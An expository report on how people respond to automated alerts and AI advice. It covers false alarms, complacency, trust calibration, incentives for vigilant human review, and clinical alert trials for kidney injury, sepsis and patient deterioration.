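The mix of alerts can account for the drop from 80% to 33% without a loss of accuracy. The groups' average scores imply that participants passed on about 28% of false alerts when half of the alerts were false, and about 23% when 86% (43 alerts) were. The second group was no more likely to be fooled by a given false alert, but it received more of them. If it had the same ability as the first group, about 31% of the alerts it passed on would be expected to be true.

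The time people spent on each alert is better evidence that false alarms affected how they worked. Participants averaged 21.4 seconds per alert when most were false and 15.6 seconds when half were. As in the chemical-plant experiments, people who could check seemed to become more careful. The extra time per alert and the larger number of false alerts together raised the average time spent per attack found from about 43 seconds to four minutes.

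The experiment shows little about whether analysts would start to ignore alerts, because participants had to make a decision about each one, had no other work to do and finished within an hour. The paper cites research by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

### Complacency during silence

While an alert is silent, people may stop looking for events themselves. Researchers call this automation bias or complacency, two terms that overlap. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define automation bias as using automated cues in place of careful checking. This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not detect it, and commission errors, in which people wrongly follow the system's advice.

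Complacency is a failure to catch a system's errors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are most prone to it when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. The paper also notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

Not every event that both the alert and the person miss is an omission error, since the person might have missed it anyway.

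The students with the miss-prone gauge alert showed no sign of complacency. They reported 95% of the faults it missed, although they also reported many faults that did not exist. They had good reason to keep watching, because there was a fault nearly half the times the alert was silent, and the experimenters had warned them about this. Complacency is more likely when misses are rare. The pilots with the perfect alert looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots without one. This was sensible while the alert worked, but they might have been slow to notice if it had failed. The experiment did not test this.

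It can be hard to tell complacency from a sensible decision to do something else. If a check always reveals an event, checking a silence pays when

(1 − negative predictive value) × L > c

where L is the loss from a miss and c is the cost of a check. When 98% of silences are correct, preventing a miss must be worth more than 50 checks. In the worked example, 40 of 9,445 silences hid an event, so it would have to be worth more than about 236. A person who skips these checks is complacent only if a miss is that harmful.

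In the chemical-plant experiments, participants checked almost no silences when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were. These checks were not worthwhile under the experiment's scoring. When participants had an extra task, they checked only about 9% of the silences that were 93% correct. Busier people relied more on silence, as accounts of complacency predict, but here doing so brought them closer to the best policy for earning points.

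A silent alert can do harm even when people check the gauges more. In quiet periods, the pilots with the miss-prone alert watched the gauges more than unaided pilots did, but in busy periods they detected far fewer failures than unaided pilots. The published results don't show how much they watched the gauges in busy periods, so they may have depended on the alert just when they had the least attention to spare.

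Much of the medical evidence for automation bias concerns explicit wrong advice, which may mislead people more than silence does. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's incorrect diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat, and another in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. Experience seems to offer only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which wrong suggestions reduced very experienced radiologists' correct ratings of mammograms from 82% to 46%.

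Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the experimenters explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. In another flight simulation, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also reduced the bias.

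## How people learn how far to trust an alert

Trust is a belief about how often an alert is right, whereas compliance and reliance are behaviors that depend partly on that belief. A nurse may think most alarms on the ward are false and still answer every one, because missing an emergency would be so serious.

A person's trust in a warning system is calibrated when their belief about its accuracy matches its measured accuracy. They need separate beliefs about how often its alerts are true and how often its silences are correct. In the worked example, 11% of alerts were true and 99.6% of silences were correct, so someone with calibrated trust would doubt any one alert but feel confident in any one silence.

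How much people trust an automated adviser only loosely predicts how often they follow it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between the two was 0.45, which leaves about 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained. Participants followed correct advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time, so they can't have distinguished the two very well. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the automation's accuracy, task difficulty and earlier experience with the automation as other influences on how much people depend on it.

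### What people learn from

People learn most directly from seeing whether an alert was right. According to research cited in *In Automation We Trust* (2020), a wrong recommendation lowers trust more than a correct one raises it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster.

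Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, followed 41 students as they got used to an aid. The students kept a drifting circle on a target and could switch to a second display to look for people in photographs. The aid was correct 70% of the time when it announced "danger" and 84% of the time when it announced "safe". The experimenters did not tell the students these figures, but gave them feedback on their performance after each of 100 trials.

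Students followed 29% of alarms without checking the photographs in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. For silences, the figure rose from 44% to 65%. Their detection scores hardly changed, but their tracking scores rose by 29%, partly because they spent more time on tracking and perhaps also because of practice.

These averages suggest that students gradually adjusted their behavior toward the aid's accuracy, but most did not. By the end, 16 of the 41 followed more than 90% of alarms without checking and 15 followed fewer than 10% without checking, even though the aid was equally accurate for all of them.

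People can learn from an alert's errors only if they notice them, and misses are harder to notice than false alarms. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave 60 students a simulated mining task. The students collected minerals by keeping the mouse on a moving drill, and could switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was ready. Each student had one of four equally sensitive alerts (d′ = 2.32), with hit rates from 67% to 91% and false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%.

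Students responded to about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between the alerts. Students whose alert missed a third of the ready carts did not check the cart unprompted significantly more often than students whose alert missed 9%. Nobody pointed out the misses, so students could discover one only if they happened to look while a cart was ready. Zuniga and colleagues also suspect that looking took too little effort for the alert's accuracy to matter.

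In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid prone to either misses or false alarms, and made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Both reduced trust by similar amounts. But people complied more with alerts from the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's theory predicts.

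Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do extra damage because they are easier to notice. The similar loss of trust fits that suggestion, but Wiczorek and colleagues' digit-search experiment is evidence against it. The consequences of an error may also affect trust. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research in which false alarms usually reduced trust less than misses did. A false alarm may only briefly interrupt a pharmacist, but a miss could lead them to dispense the wrong pill.

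Experience with one machine can also affect trust in another. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people monitored two drones, and an unreliable drone lowered their trust in a perfectly reliable one. But PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports no significant loss of trust among experienced fighter pilots when one of the drones they supervised was unreliable. Expertise may help people judge each machine separately.

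### Why learning is slow when events are rare

If the person in the worked example handled 50 cases a day, they would take 200 working days to see all 10,000 cases, including 555 alerts and 100 events. Even if someone told them about every miss, they could estimate the alert's hit rate only to within about ten percentage points from 100 events. They could estimate the share of alerts that are true to within about three points, because they would see 555 alerts. People can therefore learn how often an alert is true much sooner than they can learn how many events it misses.

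In many jobs, nobody reports all the misses. If people know only about the events they detect themselves, their evidence depends on how carefully they watch. The watchful person in the example detected 57 events with an alert and 28 without one, so the alert would seem to catch 67% of events. The less watchful person detected 57 and 16, so it would seem to catch 78%, although its true hit rate was 60%. The less carefully a person watches when the alert is silent, the better the alert appears, which gives them less reason to watch more carefully.

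Distrust can persist in a similar way, because a person who ignores an alarm may never find out whether it was true. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan of people who learn whether a machine was right only when they follow its advice. These people may never collect enough evidence to decide whether the machine is better than they are. Frequent software updates also make learning harder, because experience with one version may not apply to the next.

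Qi and Wang also describe a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, yet afterwards they still believed they had saved time. The trial dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of how much newer tools help, but it shows that people can misjudge a tool's value even after using it.

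### An experiment on trust, self-confidence and feedback

According to one theory, people follow an alert when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Eighty students judged from the lengths of bars whether products were faulty, and half of the products were. The students first worked alone, with an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.79. They then used a system that was either better than they were (d′ = 2.6) or worse (d′ = 1.05).

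All the students practiced with their system on 80 products and learned after each one whether they had judged it correctly. They then judged 200 more products, but only half still received this feedback. The table gives the results for the 200 products. Compliance and reliance are again measured by how far the cues moved students' cutoffs.

| | Better system, with feedback | Better system, no feedback | Worse system, with feedback | Worse system, no feedback |
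|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Students' d′ | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.60 |

The better system significantly improved on students' unaided performance only when they kept receiving feedback. Students with the worse system did significantly worse than students working alone, whether or not they had feedback.

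The results do not support the theory. After practice, students trusted the better system about as much as they trusted themselves (3.35 and 3.48), although it was much more accurate. They trusted the worse system less than themselves but used its cues anyway. Self-confidence was unrelated to how much they used the system or how well they did with it.

Students who reported more trust after practice relied more on the cue to let a product pass (r = 0.31) and performed better (r = 0.32). These correlations combine users of both systems, so they may partly reflect that one system deserved more trust. The paper's abstract says feedback raised trust, but its results show no significant effect. Feedback changed how students used the better system but did not measurably change how much they said they trusted it.

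Under Meyer and Kuchar's formula, ideal use would have given students a d′ of about 2.9 with the better system and 1.9 with the worse one. With feedback, students using the better system moved their cutoffs by nearly the ideal distance, about 1.2, but still performed slightly worse than the system alone. They may have followed some cues and ignored others, as in Tikhomirov and colleagues' experiment. Feedback seems to have helped them give the system close to the ideal weight on average, but not to learn when to overrule it. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that students thought of the task as teamwork and felt they should contribute even when the system was better.

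### How a better alert can weaken the person behind it

The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Experiments that vary how much of a task a machine does mostly fit this pattern, and the losses are greatest when the machine chooses the action for the person. An alert that only points to a possible event leaves that choice to the person, so it may carry less risk.

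The evidence for the pattern in alerts is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites a driving-simulator study in which false alarms had a benefit over perfect alarms. Drivers who had learned to ignore the unreliable system were less affected when it missed a critical event. In the paper's own second experiment, however, participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings. In a study by Onnasch and colleagues, students monitored gauges best with the most accurate alarm.

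A better alert can make a person less likely to notice the events it misses and still reduce the total number of undetected events. Suppose the alert's hit rate in the worked example rises from 0.60 to 0.95, and the person's detection rate for the events it misses falls from 70% to 20%. The person now fails to notice four of the five events that the alert misses, compared with 12 of 40 before, but detects 91 of the 100 events overall, up from 85. If the hit rate rose only to 0.80, the same fall in the person's detection rate would reduce the total detected to 80. The lumberjack effect makes overall detection worse only if the person's watchfulness falls by enough to outweigh the reduction in the alert's misses.

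Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that better AI also makes it more expensive to pay people to stay vigilant. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalize the argument. In a simple version of their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker can catch a share e of its errors at a personal cost of e²/2 per case. If the worker earns R for each correct result, the effort that pays best is

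e = p × R

To get the worker to catch half of the errors, the employer must set R, the payment for a correct result, at 5 if the AI is wrong once in ten cases and at 50 if it is wrong once in a hundred. The effort costs the worker only 0.125 per case either way. The employer pays much more than that because most of the money rewards results that would have been correct without checking.

Yin and colleagues prove that every payment rule based only on the accuracy of final results has this problem. As the AI's errors become rarer, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit, though possibly much more slowly than in this example. Their proof does not cover a bonus for each verified correction. In the example with one error in a hundred cases, a bonus of 50 per correction would produce the same effort at an average cost of 0.25 per case, but the worker would rarely receive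 it.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organization might rationally delay using advanced AI, accept its occasional failures or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Their model assumes workers respond to pay and effort, but real supervisors may also care about doing the job well. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the effect of incentives on human-AI collaboration as largely unexplored. The results described earlier, on accountability in a flight simulation and points in the dot experiments, are mixed.

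Qi and Wang's model concerns people who misjudge how good an AI system is. The AI attempts a project, and the worker spends t hours reviewing and correcting it:

chance of success = 1 − e^(−αs − t)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, s is the AI's scale, and α is how much scale improves its work. The worker chooses the review time they expect to produce the most successful projects. The table applies the model to projects that take an hour to set up. It compares a worker who judges α correctly with one who thinks it is twice its true value.

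| AI's success rate alone | Rate the overestimating worker expects | That worker's review time | That worker's successes per 100 hours | Successes with a correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 69 minutes | 32 | 32 |
| 18% | 33% | 32 minutes | 34 | 35 |
| 29% | 50% | None | 29 | 38 |
| 39% | 63% | None | 39 | 42 |

When the AI improves from 18% to 29%, the overestimating worker stops reviewing and completes fewer successful projects than they would without AI. Further improvement then helps, because the worker has no review left to cut. In Qi and Wang's model, workers who underestimate the AI always benefit from improvements, but less than they could.

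This is also a mathematical result, and it assumes that the worker never corrects the mistaken estimate. It is about output per hour, so it applies to alerts mainly where people can do other work in the time they save.

### Stating the accuracy, giving feedback and practicing with failures

The simplest remedy for miscalibrated trust is to tell people how accurate the alert is. They need the predictive values for their own workplace. Judging by Schuler's results and the dot experiments, though, even accurate information may not change behavior much.

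An overall figure also can't show which decisions are wrong. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments in which people using a face-matching system tended to overturn its correct decisions and fail to correct its errors. Knowing what kinds of cases the system handles badly would help them more. Knowledge at Wharton similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check.

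Feedback helped people make better use of Wiczorek and Meyer's better system, but it did not make the worse one useful. Outside the laboratory, someone must find out what the right answer was before they can give feedback. For alarms, follow-up checks can do this with fairly little effort. But in the worked example, an auditor would have to examine about 236 randomly chosen silences to find one miss.

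Practice that includes an alert's errors does not always teach people how far to trust it. Zuniga and colleagues showed every student a hit, a false alarm and a miss, then gave them three minutes of practice with an imperfect alert. The students still did not adjust their checking to the number of misses. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, participants completed 80 practice trials that included the system's errors, but they still did not use the better system well once feedback stopped.

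Yin and colleagues propose continuing to plant errors during normal work and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects. In the simple model above, planting errors in 10% of cases and paying 5 for each correction would lead the worker to catch at least half of all errors. The bonuses would cost an average of about 0.25 per case, however rare the AI's real errors became. Workers would have to be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

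Planted misses would also make an alert seem less accurate than it is. If someone switched the alert off for 40 extra events in the worked example, the supervisor would see a hit rate of 43% instead of 60%. They would trust the alert less than its real accuracy warrants, but they would have more reason to keep watching when it was silent.

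## From a correct alert to a corrected error

An alert prevents harm only if somebody corrects the problem it points to. People who trust an alert the right amount can still fail to do this, perhaps because they can't find the fault or lack the authority to stop the process. In *Understanding human management of automation errors*, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013) reviewed research on how people deal with automation errors. They divide the work into detecting, understanding and correcting an error, and argue that better design and training can improve how people do it.

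### Five steps after a true alert

The same work can be split more finely. After a true alert, a person has to:

1. notice the alert
2. find what it refers to
3. judge whether it is true
4. choose a remedy
5. carry out the remedy before the harm is done

If the person succeeds at each step 90% of the time, they correct the error after only 59% of true alerts:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Each rate here is a share of the cases that passed the previous step. Combining rates that researchers measured separately for each step can make the result look worse than it is, because a nurse who is too busy to notice an alert would often have been too busy to act on it.

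The alert in the worked example sounded for 60 of 100 events. If a proportion of 0.59 of those alerts led to a correction, the person would correct about 35 events. Suppose instead that the last step succeeds only 30% of the time, because the alert usually comes too late. The person would then correct about 12. A perfect detector, sounding for all 100 events, would raise the number corrected only to 20, while doubling the success rate of the last step would raise it to 24.

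The first three steps also limit a, the share of events that the person detects when the alert sounds. At 0.9 each, they give 0.73, barely above the 0.70 that the person in the example achieved alone. To do much better, the person would have to find some of the remaining events in other ways.

### What each step needs

The examples in the table are imaginary failures by a pipeline controller whose leak alarm is correct.

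| Step | What the person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | A signal that stands out and reaches someone on duty | The alarm appears among dozens of routine messages |
| Find what it refers to | A clear link from the alert to the problem | The alarm covers 100 miles of pipe and gives no location |
| Judge whether it is true | The raw evidence, and the time and skill to interpret it | The controller can't see the pressure readings behind the alarm |
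| Choose a remedy | Knowledge of the likely causes and of what each action would do | The controller restarts the pumps and makes the leak worse |
| Act in time | Authority, working controls and harm that is still preventable | The controller waits for a manager's permission while oil escapes |

In a similar framework by Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the right information is available and that overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. Successful intervention requires that a suitable action is feasible and that overseers are able to act, which includes having permission, skill and willingness. Feasibility depends on the action's effort, its cost and the risk that it does harm itself. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

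*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize risks, control over their own conduct (they can't be exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly.

Supervisors also need time to check the AI's work, which is easy to overlook. Faas and colleagues gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants had the answers, a sample solution and the AI's grades, so they did not lack evidence. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

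### An alert that was almost always true

Hospital alerts provide the best evidence on these steps, because researchers can measure separately whether an alert was right, what staff did about it and what happened to the patient. Most studies measure only the earlier steps. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* describes a review of 88 randomized trials of medical AI, most of which measured intermediate results such as whether doctors detected a polyp. None had reducing deaths as its primary aim.

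Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function. About 15% of hospital patients have this condition, which causes no symptoms, and staff record it in fewer than half of cases. The software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. It randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six US hospitals to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a message popped up when someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record.

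The alert was almost never false, because the software applied the medical definition of kidney injury directly to the blood tests. Laboratory errors caused false alerts for only 11 of the 6,030 patients.

| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed the kidney injury among the patient's problems | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Staff ordered an intravenous fluid drip within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
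| Staff ordered a urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Patient saw a kidney specialist within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Patient's injury worsened, or they had dialysis or died, within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Patient died within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The alert typically reached seven people with the authority to act for each patient. It offered them a link for ordering blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans, but did not suggest a treatment or identify drugs that might be harming the patient's kidneys. It did not go to nurses or pharmacists, who Wilson and colleagues think might have benefited from it. Sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that someone will notice it, but does not help them decide how to treat the patient.

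The small change in care could explain why patients did no better. The alert raised the share of patients with a recorded kidney injury by seven percentage points. Even if recognizing the injury halved the risk of a bad outcome for these extra patients, the overall rate would fall by only about 0.7 points. Wilson and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall of about five points. Their confidence interval runs from 1.4 points fewer bad outcomes to 2.7 points more, so a benefit of 0.7 points is possible, but the trial provides no evidence for it.

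*A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes a similar failure in an earlier trial with about 2,400 patients at a single US hospital. The system paged a clinician and a pharmacist within an hour and gave them a link to treatment guidelines. Staff did not manage the injuries differently, and patients did no better.

### Adding a remedy to the alert

Alerts in later trials gave staff more guidance on what to do. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested alerts for patients who had a kidney injury and were taking drugs that could make it worse. The obvious remedy was to stop the drug. Zoler (2022) reported in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that the trial included more than 5,000 patients and that doctors who received the alerts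 stopped significantly more of these drugs. Outcomes improved in a subgroup of patients, which is weaker evidence than an improvement across the whole trial.

Li, Wu and colleagues' (2024) *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports a randomized trial with 2,208 patients in which the kidney alert came with a "care bundle", a set of recommended measures. Doctors diagnosed more kidney injuries and treated more patients, but kidney function and other outcomes did not improve.

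*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients whose doctors received alerts were no less likely to die, but their kidney injuries were less likely to get worse. They were also more likely to see a kidney specialist and to have dialysis, and less likely to receive painkillers that can harm the kidneys.

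Attaching a remedy to an alert seems to make staff more likely to act, but it can't make a weak remedy work. Wilson and colleagues note that acute kidney injury has no definitive treatment. If that is the main obstacle, a more accurate or noticeable alert would not remove it.

### Sending the alert to someone who can respond

A patient getting worse on an ordinary ward is a more promising case, since hospitals have teams trained to help. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* reports that most failures to rescue such patients occur before the team arrives, when individual staff at the bedside don't measure the warning signs, don't recognize them or don't call the team.

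Some hospitals therefore send alerts past the bedside staff. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes an early example, a system at a British hospital that passed abnormal vital signs directly to a rapid-response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study compared one period with a later one, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

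*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a much larger program, in which software identified patients at high risk of deteriorating. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2020), nurses working remotely reviewed these patients' records and passed the results to rapid-response teams at the hospitals. The nurses could check each alert without leaving other patients, and the teams had the skill and equipment to respond.

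Kaiser Permanente (2020), the health system that ran the program, reports that 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert, compared with 20.4% of similar patients without the program. Fewer went into intensive care (17.7% vs. 20.9%), and hospital stays were shorter (6.7 days vs. 7.5).

Escobar and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Deaths were 23% lower with the program in the raw figures, and 16% lower (confidence interval 10% to 22%) after adjustment for known differences between the groups. Unmeasured differences could account for some of the remaining 16%. The study also tested the whole program, including the nurses and the teams, so it can't show what the software would have achieved alone.

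Passing an alert from one person to another adds a step that can fail. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, adding a handover to the original five steps would lower the share of true alerts that lead to a correction from 59% to 53%. But if the handover works 90% of the time and specialists succeed at each of the other five steps 95% of the time, the share rises to 70%.

### Two trials with fewer deaths

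In the trial by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, an AI system used recordings of the heart's electrical activity to estimate each patient's risk of dying. Its report and a warning message about patients at high risk went straight to doctors. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. Topol reports that deaths within 90 days were 17% lower in the group with alerts, a statistically significant difference.

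The benefit was mainly among patients whose recordings indicated a high risk, as we would expect if the alert caused it. According to ConsultantLive's *AI electrocardiogram alert intervention reduces all cause mortality*, high-risk patients whose doctors received an alert had a 31% lower death rate (confidence interval 10% to 47%) than those whose doctors did not. They also received more intensive care. Of the high-risk patients whose doctors received an alert, 0.2% died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of the others. Few patients died this way, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

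This alert was much less specific than the kidney alert. It warned doctors that a patient was in danger, and they had to work out why. But they could respond by watching the patient more closely or moving them to intensive care. A vague alert can apparently be more useful than a precise one if the recipient can respond effectively.

NEJM Journal Watch summarizes another randomized trial, which tested a warning system based on what nurses write in patients' records. The trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, each of which either had the system or did not. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others. This is about one fewer death per 250 admissions.

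Assigning whole units reduces a risk in the kidney trial, where the same doctors often treated patients with and without alerts. Doctors who learned from the alerts could have improved the care of both groups, which would have hidden some of the benefit, though Wilson and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. The drawback of assigning units is that 74 units provide fewer independent comparisons than the number of patients suggests.

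### Alerts that come too late

Sepsis can kill quickly but is treatable with antibiotics, so the timing of an alert matters as much as its accuracy. True alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals have used, can arrive too late to help. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall. This fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

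The model had apparently learned to recognize patients whom doctors were already worried about, and a correct alert for such a patient does not improve detection.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites an evaluation of a widely used sepsis model in 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms in 17% of stays without sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. The updated software that Wong and colleagues evaluated did better, but its warnings, which come hours ahead, save lives only if staff act on them.

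The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, asks clinicians to confirm each alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. That works out to death rates of roughly 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it.

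That comparison is between faster and slower responses to the same alert, so it can't establish whether patients would have done worse without TREWS. Response times also weren't randomized. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with clearer symptoms, or on wards where they had more time, and those patients might have survived more often for reasons unrelated to the alert.

According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, at one hospital TREWS replaced a simpler alert that popped up whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. The hospital had 285 beds and no teaching program, so the use of TREWS was not limited to large academic centers.

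A randomized trial in Thailand provides better evidence that a sepsis alert can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had an AI alert and about 60% when they did not. At three hours, the difference was 5.5 percentage points. Antibiotics within the first hour could improve survival only for the additional patients treated in that time, about eight in every hundred. Any reduction in deaths would therefore be much smaller than the increase in prompt treatment, and a trial would need many more patients to detect it.

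### Corrections that do harm

A response to a true alert can also make matters worse. At the two hospitals without teaching programs in the kidney trial, 59 of 379 patients with alerts (15.6%) died, compared with 33 of 386 without alerts (8.6%). The death rate among patients with kidney injuries at these hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without them, but this difference could be due to chance.

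Wilson and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths by staff giving patients too much fluid, by who received the alerts or by staff receiving too many other alerts. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important problems, or made them feel they had to act when it was not medically necessary, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit. Large teaching hospitals may also have more safeguards against errors such as wrong drug doses.

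The researchers decided to compare teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and they describe the finding as a hypothesis for further research. The difference is more likely to be due to chance than if they had predicted it. But the trial still gives reason to doubt their earlier assumption that the alert carried minimal risk, even though its order form offered only low-risk tests.

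People who supervise an automated system can do a different kind of harm by overriding it when it is right. Suppose that a share m of the system's decisions are wrong, and that the supervisor corrects a share k of the wrong decisions and overturns a share w of the right ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the overrides help only if

m·k > (1 − m)·w

In a follow-up experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an aid that recommended one of two maneuvers. They rejected 43% of its wrong recommendations and 25% of its right ones, which suggests that they sometimes recognized the aid's errors. But if an aid were wrong in 10 of 100 cases, overrides at these rates would correct about four errors and create 22. Overrides would reduce the total number of errors only if the aid were wrong more than 36% of the time.

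A supervisor must be more selective about overriding a system when the system is more accurate. Suppose one decision in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong override is as bad as an uncorrected error. A supervisor who corrects 80% of the errors then does more harm than good if they also overturn more than about 0.8% of the right decisions. If an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, that limit rises to about 8%.

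An alert can make this easier by limiting the decisions the supervisor considers overriding. In the worked example, 1% of all cases were events, compared with 11% of the cases that set off the alert. If a supervisor intervened only in those cases and corrected 80% of the events among them, they could wrongly intervene in almost 10% of the false alarms before doing more harm than good.

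## Alerts for people who supervise automated systems and AI agents

Someone who supervises ten robots, a sector full of aircraft or several AI agents can look closely at only one at a time, so an alert is useful mainly because it shows them where to look next. A nurse who gets an alert about a patient, by contrast, is usually already looking after that patient.

### One person, many processes

Suppose a supervisor checks ten robots in rotation and spends a minute on each. A robot that fails waits five minutes, on average, for its next check. Now add an alert that detects half of the failures and brings the supervisor to the failed robot within a minute. It also raises 12 false alarms an hour, and each takes a minute to dismiss. The false alarms use up a fifth of the supervisor's time, so a full rotation takes 12.5 minutes instead of ten, and a failure that the alert misses waits 6.25 minutes.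 The average wait is still shorter than before:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6.25 ≈ 3.6 minutes

The alert would stop being useful at about 27 false alarms an hour, when they would take up 44% of the supervisor's time.

This assumes that the supervisor keeps checking the robots in rotation. If they look at a robot only when its alert sounds, a failure that the alert misses goes unnoticed until the damage becomes obvious, so s in the detection equation is zero. But if the supervisor already had too many robots to check, u was close to zero too, and even a poor alert would help them find more failures.

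### Air traffic alerts in service

A short-term conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are too close together or soon will be. It leaves much less time to act than the Conflict Probe does.

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 of these alerts, recorded in West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three controllers reviewed them and judged 313 false. In 229 cases there was only one aircraft, but radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts gave different positions, which the software treated as two aircraft about to collide. Another 29 alerts came from similar phantom positions. The other 55 false alerts involved two aircraft that were far enough apart, and Diack and colleagues blame these largely on controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record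 just before it left their airspace.

Only 0.6% of the alerts were true, far below the 25% at which people responded slowly in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. But there was only about one alert a day, so at a minute each, checking them all would have taken a little over five hours in 11 months, which is little time to spend if it might prevent a collision.

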